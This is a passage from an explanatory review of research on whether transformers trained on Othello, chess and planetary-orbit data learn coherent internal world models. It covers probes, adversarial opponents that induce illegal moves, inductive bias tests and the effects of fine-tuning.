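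Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, regardless of the board position. The move number helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are impossible in the first few moves, rarely legal for some time after that, and more often legal towards the end. After the opening, it is only a heuristic because it no longer determines whether a corner is legal.

Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network had learned a bag of independent local heuristics, but they could not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside them.

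### Later tests of the rule account

Later evidence is mixed. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested whether individual neurons follow rules for flipping discs. A typical rule concerned one square, one direction and the number of discs to flip. For each move, Maar identified the neurons that matched the rules that applied and replaced the activity of all the others with averages. If neurons follow these rules, the remaining ones should have flipped the correct discs. They did no better than a network with every neuron averaged, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons unchanged.

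Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons apply readable rules. "Mild" is fair because the experiment covered only one family of rules, Maar had checked the set-up thoroughly on only one example, and Maar says in the post that it could have a bug.

Singh and colleagues came closer to confirming the account for legal moves. They fitted small decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from the board using at most four yes-or-no questions. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network kept most of its accuracy when the researchers replaced these neurons with the trees, but lost much more when they deleted the neurons.

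A more specific test switched off only the neurons for one pattern. On squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where another pattern did. The neurons are clearly selective, but the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than nine cases out of ten, so other parts of the network must support it too.

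The neurons that don't fit may follow longer rules or none at all. In a thesis, Zhiyuan Zhang breaks the computation of a transformer trained on the game into sparse features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features matched a readable rule almost perfectly, but only 1.8% did in the sixth. Part of this decline could be because researchers lack suitable concepts for describing the features. So "bag of heuristics" reasonably describes the parts that researchers have decoded, but applying it to the rest is a guess.

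### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to both of Li and colleagues' models. To test compression, they used pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

| Test | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
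| Valid games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Valid games, 50% random detours | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The synthetic-game model also completed 97% of games when half its moves were the legal moves it ranked lowest. The championship model failed much as the shortest-path taxi models did. With detours on 1% of moves, it completed 66% of games, while about 55% of 60-move games would contain no detour. It can therefore handle a few detours, but not many.

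Older tests had already shown a difference between the two models. Li and colleagues reported an illegal-move rate about 500 times higher for the championship model, and more than five times as many errors in reading its board. Vafa and colleagues are therefore not quite right that older tests make the two models look similar, but the difference is much harder to overlook in the newer tests.

The model trained on random synthetic games may have learned the rules better than the one trained on expert games partly because it had nearly 180 times as many games. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that the number of games matters a great deal. Their GPT-2 trained from random weights had an error rate of 5.6% on the full championship dataset of roughly 120,000 games, and 13.6% after training on 200,000 synthetic games. The error rate dropped below 0.1% only with millions of synthetic games. Expert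 games are more predictable, so these figures don't show which kind of game is better for learning the rules. Running the compression and detour tests on a model trained on about 100,000 synthetic games would help separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The compression score of 0.98 also has a narrower basis than the Manhattan scores. The researchers drew the shared boards from 1,000 random games, which rarely reach the same board after the first few moves, so the two histories in each pair differ only in the opening. The continuations run to the end of the game, however, so the test would still detect an early difference that caused errors later.

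The synthetic-game model is also imperfect late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with an error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the top-ranked move. Always playing the top-ranked move would almost never produce an illegal move, but sampling from the model's probabilities sometimes would. Nanda and colleagues also found that the board becomes harder to read from the model near the end of the game.

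### One network or two?

The puzzle is more interesting because the coherent model and the bag of heuristics are almost certainly the same network. Vafa and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released, and Nanda and colleagues used the released weights of the synthetic-game model. The note on the A4 rule uses the probe directions that Nanda had found, which are meaningful only for the weights they came from, since another training run would arrange the network's internal activity differently. The note doesn't name its weights file, but its use of these directions makes it safe to infer that it studied the same network.

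A single network therefore scores between 0.98 and 1.00 on the coherence tests even though it contains rules that are sometimes false. The tests measure only outputs, so a network can score well whether it uses one simple procedure or thousands of overlapping rules.

### Can many local rules be an algorithm?

The obvious way to compute the board is to start with the four central discs and replay the moves in order, flipping discs after each. That takes up to 60 steps, and each depends on the one before. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about 60 layers to replay a whole game this way, but Othello-GPT has only eight.

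When a layer processes the current move, it can use only what the layers below it computed at earlier moves. The finished board for the previous move appears near the top of the network, so the lower layers can't use it. The network therefore has to work with boards that are only partly correct.

Maar describes a possible mechanism for this, in which many attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves on which the disc changed colour. This description predicted the attention layers' colour outputs with 82% accuracy, so the real mechanism is more complicated. Maar also found that each layer's representation of the board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse, as one would expect if each layer could track the board through only a limited number of moves.

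A network with this design would look like a mass of local checks even if it were computing something exactly. Binary addition is a good comparison. The method taught in school works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column overflows, but a parallel circuit can work out every carry at once. A column receives a carry if some column to its right has a 1 in both numbers and every column in between has at least one 1. The circuit needs a separate detector for each pair of columns and contains no loop. It always adds correctly, though someone who examined its parts one by one might call it a bag of pattern detectors.

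The pattern neurons in Othello-GPT resemble this circuit. A move is legal if and only if at least one of its 15 to 18 patterns is present, so a full set of accurate detectors joined by "or" would be the rule of the game in parallel form, and "heuristic" is too weak a term for these neurons. The term does fit the A4 rule, which is false in some positions, where the network gets the right answer only because other neurons outweigh it. The rule is a heuristic even if the combined result is nearly always correct.

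Exact solutions are possible in theory. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Liu, Ash and others, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, which proved that shallow transformers can represent any finite automaton. One way to save depth is to combine moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so that 60 moves take six rounds instead of 60. This is easy for the walker on a line of five positions, because the combined effect of any block of moves fits in a table with five entries.

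Othello has far more states. Each of the 64 squares has three possibilities, which gives up to 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, arrangements of discs. No network could store what a block of moves does to each of them, so an exact shortcut would have to exploit the structure of the game. Liu and colleagues also trained their transformers to predict the states directly, whereas Othello-GPT never receives a board during training. Their result removes the objection that eight layers are too few in principle, but it doesn't establish that Othello-GPT found an exact method, and its occasional illegal moves suggest that it didn't.

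An algorithm might differ from a bag of heuristics in that a short recipe could generate all its rules. In the adder, one sentence describes every detector. In the Othello network, the neuron for A4 works only in its own column, but other neurons might apply the same rule, shifted, elsewhere on the board. "Algorithm" would be the better word if most of the network's rules turned out to be shifted copies of a few templates, but "bag of heuristics" would be hard to avoid if each region of the board had its own unrelated exceptions.

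## Chess against opponents that seek out illegal moves

The Othello experiments left open whether a network can learn a usable internal board from human games, because the editing techniques that worked on the model trained on random games gave poor results on the one trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model had seen too few games, and turned to chess, where millions are available. Karvonen could read and edit the chess models' internal board. Two years later, in a harsher test, most models of a similar kind broke the rules in nearly every game.

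### Karvonen's model of human games

Karvonen trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million weights, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The input was ordinary chess notation, one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying stored games.

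Linear probes identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the vector for that piece from the network's activity, and sampled five new moves without changing the move list in the input. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the sampled moves were legal on a board without that piece, usually because the model still moved it. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit had side effects, such as making nearby pawns harder to read.

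The model also estimated how good the players were. After 20 random opening moves, it scored 16.7% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. Adding a vector for "high skill" raised this to 43.2%. A probe classified 99.4% of games with such openings as games between weak players, so much of the model's poor play was probably imitation.

### Soundness

All these figures are averages, whereas Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ask whether a model ever breaks the rules. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of legal moves after a game *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the move the model plays. The model is *sound* if *m*(*s*) is in *W*(*s*) for every legal, unfinished game *s*, so a single such game that leads to an illegal move proves the model unsound.

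Soundness doesn't require the model to treat every legal move as possible. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that rules out learning a language exactly from examples alone, whereas a model that produces only valid sequences is possible in theory. Soundness also needs no probability threshold, such as the one that had a large effect on the compression scores in Manhattan.

A sound model may still have very little information about the state, like a model of the walker that always predicts "stay". No chess move is always legal, so a sound chess model needs a great deal of information about the position.

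### The models and their opponents

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million weights each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games, respectively. The others are Millionbase (500,000 high-quality games), Stockfish (8 million games the engine played against opponents of varying strength) and Lichess (16 million human games).

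The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second, which I call *legal-move training*, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal squares at each step. The other two each add a linear probe to one of these and train the network to make the board readable by the probe while it learns to predict moves.

In each test game the model plays Black and a program plays White. The five programs always make legal moves, but they choose them differently:

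- The *random* opponent picks any legal move.
- The *friendly* opponent plays the legal move that the model considers most probable for White.
- The *detour* opponent plays the legal move that the model considers least probable, as in the adversarial detours in Manhattan.
- The *board* opponent plays the move after which a probe on the network's last layer is most wrong about the position.
- The *illegal-move* opponent plays the move after which the model gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

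Suppose the illegal-move opponent is playing White and has three legal moves. The model's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 1% after the first move, 6% after the second, and 40% after the third, so the opponent plays the third. If no legal reply has a probability above 40%, a model that always plays its most probable move will then play an illegal one. Otherwise the game continues, and the opponent repeats the search on its next turn.

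Each evaluation starts from 1,000 different openings of ten moves, five by each side, taken from the model's own training games.

### How often the opponents succeeded

On ordinary unseen games, the models trained on the largest dataset of each kind made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The table shows how often each opponent led two of these models to make an illegal move. Both models had ordinary next-token training and always played their most probable move. The last column shows results for the Lichess test when it started after 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening.

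| Opponent | Random games (10 million) | Lichess (16 million) | Lichess, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Detour | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Board | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Illegal-move | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

The illegal-move opponent succeeded almost every time against most of the 24 models. The Lichess model seems much sounder than the random-game model, the reverse of the pattern in Manhattan and Othello. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves and so keeps the game in positions similar to those it was trained on, and the results from random openings support this. Imitating weak players can't explain the extra failures, because the training data contain no illegal moves.

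The Lichess model also has fewer chances to fail because its games are shorter. Its games against the random opponent lasted 50 moves on average, compared with 107 for the random-game model, probably because the Lichess model often checkmates this opponent. The random-game model fails about six times as often per game, but only about three times as often per move.

An opponent's "success" includes games where the model wrongly declares the game over. Against the random-game model, the illegal-move opponent forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. No game in that model's training data ended by resignation, so its false endings are mistakes. The Lichess model's false endings may not be mistakes, because 70% of its training games stopped early, usually just after a blunder. They are weak evidence that the model has the rules wrong, and they account for about three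 quarters of the friendly opponent's successes against it.

### Which training choices helped

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests with models that sampled each token from their four most probable ones. The illegal-move opponent then had these success rates:

| Training games | Next token | Next token + probe | Legal-move training | Legal-move training + probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
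| Random, 2 million | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Random, 10 million | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.959 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 0.654 | 0.616 | 0.979 | 0.977 |

Sampling raised the rate for the plain Lichess model from 39% to 65% but hardly changed it for the random-game models, which were already close to 100%.

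More training data helped, although the success rates for random games barely show it. When the models always played their most probable move, the opponent needed an average of 21 moves to draw an illegal move from the model trained on 500,000 random games, and 52 from the one trained on 10 million.

Legal-move training raised the Lichess model's share of legal moves on ordinary games from 99.85% to 99.98%, but made it fail far more often against every opponent with a reported comparison. A model trained to treat all legal moves alike doesn't learn to play well, so its games run long. They averaged 132 moves against the random opponent. The training games stop at 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many models become extremely unreliable beyond that length.

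This probably explains most of the failures. The random opponent succeeded in 91% of games against the Lichess model with legal-move training, but in the paper's breakdown only 15 percentage points come from illegal moves and 2 from false endings. That model makes illegal moves at about the same rate per move as the plain model. With 10 million random games, legal-move training lengthened the average game against the illegal-move opponent from 52 moves to 81, which is better evidence that the training helps.

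The length limit can't explain all the errors. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, which represents positions in a sequence differently and handles long games better. Most of these models' errors came before move 150, and the illegal-move opponent still got the plain Lichess version to make an illegal move in 66% of games.

### Did the predictions depend on the board?

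Training with a probe made the board almost perfectly readable. In the Lichess model, the probe's accuracy on occupied squares rose from 91.8% to 99.99%, but the illegal-move opponent's success rate fell only from about 39% to 35%. By contrast, Toshniwal and colleagues found that access to the board during training improved chess models trained on little data, so supplying the board is evidently more useful than requiring a network to report it.

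The board opponent made the probes less accurate, but this seldom led the Lichess model to make illegal moves. Of the illegal moves it did make, 81% were also illegal on the board the probe decoded, and the figure was 98% for the version trained with a probe. The last layer often contained the correct information, yet the model still output a move that contradicted it.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the direction in the last layer's activity that would most improve the next-token prediction with the direction that would most improve the board reading. The two were almost at right angles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to a right angle.

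The study of these opponents concludes that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of the models. That conclusion is too strong, because the study didn't edit the boards and all its probes read the last layer. Karvonen edited the board one layer at a time in the smaller model. With edits to the best middle layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board. With edits to the last layer, 42.5% were legal, barely more than the 41.0% without any edit. A network may use its board in the middle layers and no longer need it by the last. The two studies used different models, so Karvonen's results can't show what happens inside the newer ones, but the same edits in their middle layers would be a fair test of whether the boards have a causal role.

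### Wrong rules or a wrong board

The model could make an illegal move because it has the position wrong or because it has a rule wrong. Only moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly indicate a wrong position. The most common errors were of other kinds, such as moving a piece that is blocked or can't answer a check, jumping over pieces, or castling illegally. The model made more of these rule-related errors against the opponent that sought out illegal moves than against the other opponents.

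A network that is given the board position does not have to track it. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a transformer of this kind with 270 million weights. All its moves were legal on ordinary test positions. About 97% were legal on rearranged starting positions, which never appeared in training, and 90.2% were legal on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. Transformers can therefore learn the rules well enough to apply them to strange boards, at least on average, but nobody searched for the positions where this model would fail.

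*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, which tests whether networks can track the position without having to choose moves. The networks were trained to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters, and an answer counted as correct only if every detail was right. On human games, performance levelled off at about 18 million weights. On random games of the same length, designs continued to differ in performance up to the largest size, about 43 million weights. Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward, did much better than transformers at the two smallest sizes. Tracking errors can therefore go unnoticed on human games, which may partly explain why the Lichess model failed more often after random openings.

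### Average accuracy and the worst case

A model with a low average error rate can still fail often against an opponent that seeks out its errors. The plain Lichess model errs on about 0.15% of moves in ordinary games. White typically has about 30 legal moves, so if errors were independent and occurred at that rate, at least one of White's moves would lead to an error on 4.4% of turns. Over 20 turns, an opponent that always found such a move would succeed in 59% of games, more than the 39% observed. This comparison is rough because real errors cluster and hostile play leads to unusual positions. Still, an opponent could succeed in 39% of games without exposing any deep confusion about chess.

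The appropriate standard depends on the claim. Karvonen's edits support the claim that a network contains a board and uses it, and an occasional illegal move doesn't undermine that. The claim that a model always follows the rules of chess requires soundness, and Balogh and Jelasity have refuted it for their models. Strictly, the length limit alone would have been enough to refute it, because legal chess games can run far beyond 150 moves. The success rates and the length of the games are more informative than the finding that the models are unsound.

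The theorems about competent agents require a failure rate below 1 on every achievable goal, so they don't cover an agent that always fails at such a goal. If a chess model always plays its most probable move, an opponent that has induced an illegal move can replay that game from the same opening and force the same mistake every time.

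## Planetary orbits

The taxi, Othello and chess tests examine each model on the task it was trained to do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model can apply what it learned to new tasks in the same world. Their main example comes from astronomy. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made the planets' positions highly predictable. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling objects.

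Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicts orbits almost perfectly, but it failed badly when they tested whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. Two later studies give reasons to think that such a model may still have learned something coherent.

### The inductive bias probe

A small dataset never determines how to treat new cases, so a model that learns from it has to extrapolate. The model's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. Vafa and colleagues argue that if a model has learned a world's states, it should extrapolate according to those states.

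Their *inductive bias probe*, which produced the walker results described earlier, tests this by fine-tuning the network, which means training it a little further. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers give every position a new random label, fine-tune the original network on 100 labelled histories, and check how it labels other histories.

The histories "right" and "right, right, left" end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. A network that extrapolates by position gives the first two the same label in every round. It gives the third a different label in about half the rounds, because the random labels for positions 2 and 3 differ about half the time. A network that merges positions 2 and 3 gives all three histories the same label in every round. Detecting the merger takes more than one round, since the two positions may happen to have the same label in any single round.

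The probe produces two scores, one for giving histories in the same state the same label and one for keeping different states apart. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. As with the compression and distinction tests, a high score on only one means little.

On the walker, the trained transformer scored 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for telling positions apart. If the scales are linear, it gave two histories ending at the same position the same label about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and gave histories ending at different positions different labels about 34% of the time, compared with an ideal of 50%. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.27 and 0.74, so learning to predict moves made the network more consistent but slightly worse at telling positions apart.

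All five network designs scored well when the line had two positions and worse as the researchers increased the number to five, and the transformer did worst throughout. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* says the networks' ability "faded fast" as the examples became more complex, but a line with five positions is still simple.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

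Two random Othello games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore seem to track the board just by checking which moves had occurred. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings with the same ten moves in different orders, all ending on the same board. They assigned random labels to the boards along the way, as they had to the walker's positions.

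They also fine-tuned the networks on three more natural tasks, such as deciding after each move which colour has more discs. The table compares networks with random initial weights to networks first trained to predict Othello moves.

| Network | Same board, same label | Different boards kept apart | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
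| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

Learning Othello left the transformer's first score unchanged and lowered its second considerably. By this measure, the network that had never processed a game had a stronger tendency to extrapolate based on the board. This is odd because learning Othello also made the transformer far better at counting discs, which depends only on the board.

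Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on the three natural tasks. They cite correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance and a ratio that combines the two scores, but omit the signs. Correlations recalculated from the published tables are almost exactly the same size, and they show that a higher ratio goes with *worse* performance. Much of this effect comes from the untrained RNN, whose nearly random labels give it a very high ratio. But among the five pretrained networks, the RNN also has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. The Othello scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a network can use the board for something new.

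The networks may extrapolate from the set of legal next moves rather than from the true state. To test this, Vafa and colleagues split the second score by whether different states have the same legal moves. On boards, the transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the walker, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. All five designs showed a statistically significant gap in both worlds. But the networks only partly merge states with the same legal moves, since a network that went purely by legal moves would score 0 on those states.

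The distance between positions could also explain part of the gap. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 share their legal moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart on average. A network that gave nearby positions similar labels would show the same pattern. Comparing the pair 2 and 3 with the pair 1 and 2 would separate the explanations, because both pairs are neighbours but only the first has the same legal moves.

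Another experiment, which fine-tuned networks to output the entire Othello board, supports the grouping more directly. The networks often got some discs wrong, but their boards frequently had exactly the right set of legal moves. Apparently, the errors were mostly in discs that did not affect which moves were legal. The Manhattan model similarly grouped intersections with the same exits.

### Training a transformer on orbits

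For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. A training sequence lists the coordinates of every body at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided a range of 100 astronomical units (AU) on each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens, making 25 passes through the data.

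The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems (R² > 0.9999). One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Because these quantities are continuous, the researchers couldn't just check whether two inputs had the same state. They created 100 small datasets in which the answer was a linear function of the state, and compared the fine-tuned transformers with an *oracle*, a simple model that received the true state as its input. A transformer with the right inductive bias should give two inputs similar answers across the datasets whenever the oracle does. But the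 transformers often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The force should point toward the sun and grow as the planet approaches it, but many of the predicted forces did neither. A different oracle, which averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states, predicted the forces well, so the labels were enough for any predictor that had the state in a usable form.

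### Five formulas for one force

To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula that fits the data. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ as the two masses and *r* as the distance between the bodies, the force should be proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The program found this formula every time it analysed the oracle's predictions. For the transformer, it found a different one for each of five samples:

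| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. The force they give can never vary by more than a factor of 1.9, whereas halving the distance should quadruple it.

The disagreement among the five formulas suggests that no short formula fits the transformer's predictions well. Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They drew all five samples at random from the same test data, and one fine-tuned network with fixed weights made all the predictions. If that network followed any simple law, the program should have found roughly the same formula each time. The disagreement is still good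 evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

The comparison with the oracle is also slightly unfair. The oracle received each planet's mass directly, but the transformer could hardly infer it from the positions, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left distance as the only unknown within each orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula for that model was *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which does decrease with distance but is still wrong.

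### A small test of language models

An appendix describes a version of the test for three 2025 language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun and the strength of the force at ten of them. They asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces.

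Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to *m*₁ for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. None of these formulas includes distance, but a formula containing only a mass could fit even accurate predictions fairly well. In the published plots, the true force changes by about a quarter or less within most of the five systems, while it differs more than tenfold between them. The experiment tested whether the models would recognize an unlabelled column of numbers as a case of Newton's law, not whether they knew the law. All three models have since been superseded.

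### A poor map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the orbit model receives its data. Each of the 7,000 bins on an axis has its own vector, which starts out random. Before training, the vectors of neighbouring bins are no more related than those of distant bins, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

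Liu and colleagues searched the model that Vafa and colleagues had released for a direction along which the vectors lined up in the right order. The best direction gave an R² of about 0.86 on each axis. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they plotted a circular orbit from these estimates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

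They studied the conditions for a good map with smaller transformers trained on simple waves in one dimension. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the vectors longer than about eight numbers brought no further improvement, but reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a great deal.

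Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because a network that can't determine distances can't calculate forces. This seems too strong, since they measured only the input vectors, and only linearly, as they acknowledge. The model's predictions are off by far less than 11 AU, so it must recover the positions somewhere.

### Ellipses or forces

The simplest way to provide a good map is to give the network continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that dividing them into bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a network uses its own predictions as input, a small mistake leads to a larger one, and the simulated planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such mistakes. With the right amount of noise,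 continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size tested.

The researchers then varied the number of past positions available to the network and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first set describes the ellipse by its length, its width, and a vector pointing from the sun towards the planet's closest approach. The second set is the strength and components of the force.

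| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

It makes sense that a network given only two positions would calculate the force. Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last step, so its next position would be twice the current one minus the previous one. Gravity adds the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step. The network needs the law of gravity only to calculate that acceleration. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star whose gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at that distance. In the researchers' units a time step is 0.2, and two successive positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Repeating the last step gives (1.020, 0.199). Subtracting 1 × 0.2² from the first coordinate for gravity gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

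With 100 past positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. This model predicts more accurately than the two-position model because, according to Liu and colleagues, it is more resistant to noise. So a developer who wanted the best forecasts would choose the model that encodes ellipses.

According to the plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, models without the right assumptions often learn a strategy that "does not reflect the true physical mechanism". Such a model can still be coherent. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa. Kepler's description therefore distinguishes exactly the same states as Newton's. It also fully describes the data that Vafa and colleagues used. They ignored the planets' pull on each other and calculated each orbit by solving Kepler's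 equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Training would therefore not have penalized a model for representing ellipses without forces.

A model organized around ellipses could do badly on the orbit version of the inductive bias probe, because that version uses linear functions of Newton's variables. For example, a planet's speed depends on the length of its ellipse through a square root, so the model would have to learn a curved relationship from 100 examples. But reliance on ellipses can't easily explain very different answers for nearly identical states, because ellipses change smoothly with position and velocity.

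It is unclear how far this reply applies to the original transformer. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates, a fixed time step and a star of fixed mass. They didn't look for ellipses in the model of Vafa and colleagues. They also relied only on linear probes, and didn't edit the encoded forces or ellipses to see whether the predictions changed. They didn't run the inductive bias probe on either kind of network, so the two-position model may encode forces almost perfectly and still fail to apply them to a new task.

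### Does fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test itself. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it could destroy knowledge that the network had beforehand. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force out of the same kind of transformer, using 50 sets of orbits with unfamiliar conditions:

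| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The frozen network contains much more information about the force than the fine-tuned predictions suggest. Since this network also uses bins, the result is evidence against the idea that a poor map at the input makes forces impossible to recover. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the network's deeper layers most, and that speed and distance from the star became harder to read from those layers.

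They blame narrow data, because every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That is a reasonable explanation for the poor force vectors in our solar system, where all the planets orbit one star. It fits the five strange formulas less well, because the 10,000 systems used to derive them had stars of different masses, according to Vafa and colleagues.

Internò and colleagues also say that they recovered Newton's inverse-square law from the frozen network. The formula they found contains the term 1/*r*², but also a leftover function of distance and stellar mass. A correlation of 0.91 can't establish the law either, because a network that encoded the wrong power of distance could score just as well. At distances spread evenly between 1 and 3, for example, 1/*r* and 1/*r*² have a correlation of 0.99. An average error of 25% is also large enough to be consistent with the wrong power.

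These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, who tested how a network handles a new task rather than what it contains. A network that contains a rough version of the force but loses it when trained to predict forces has a poor inductive bias towards Newton's law. But the objection rules out the stronger conclusion that the network never represented anything like a force. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted poorly and linear probes on them had errors of about 140%, but fine-tuning a whole network cut the error to 18%, so most of that skill must have come from the fine-tuning.

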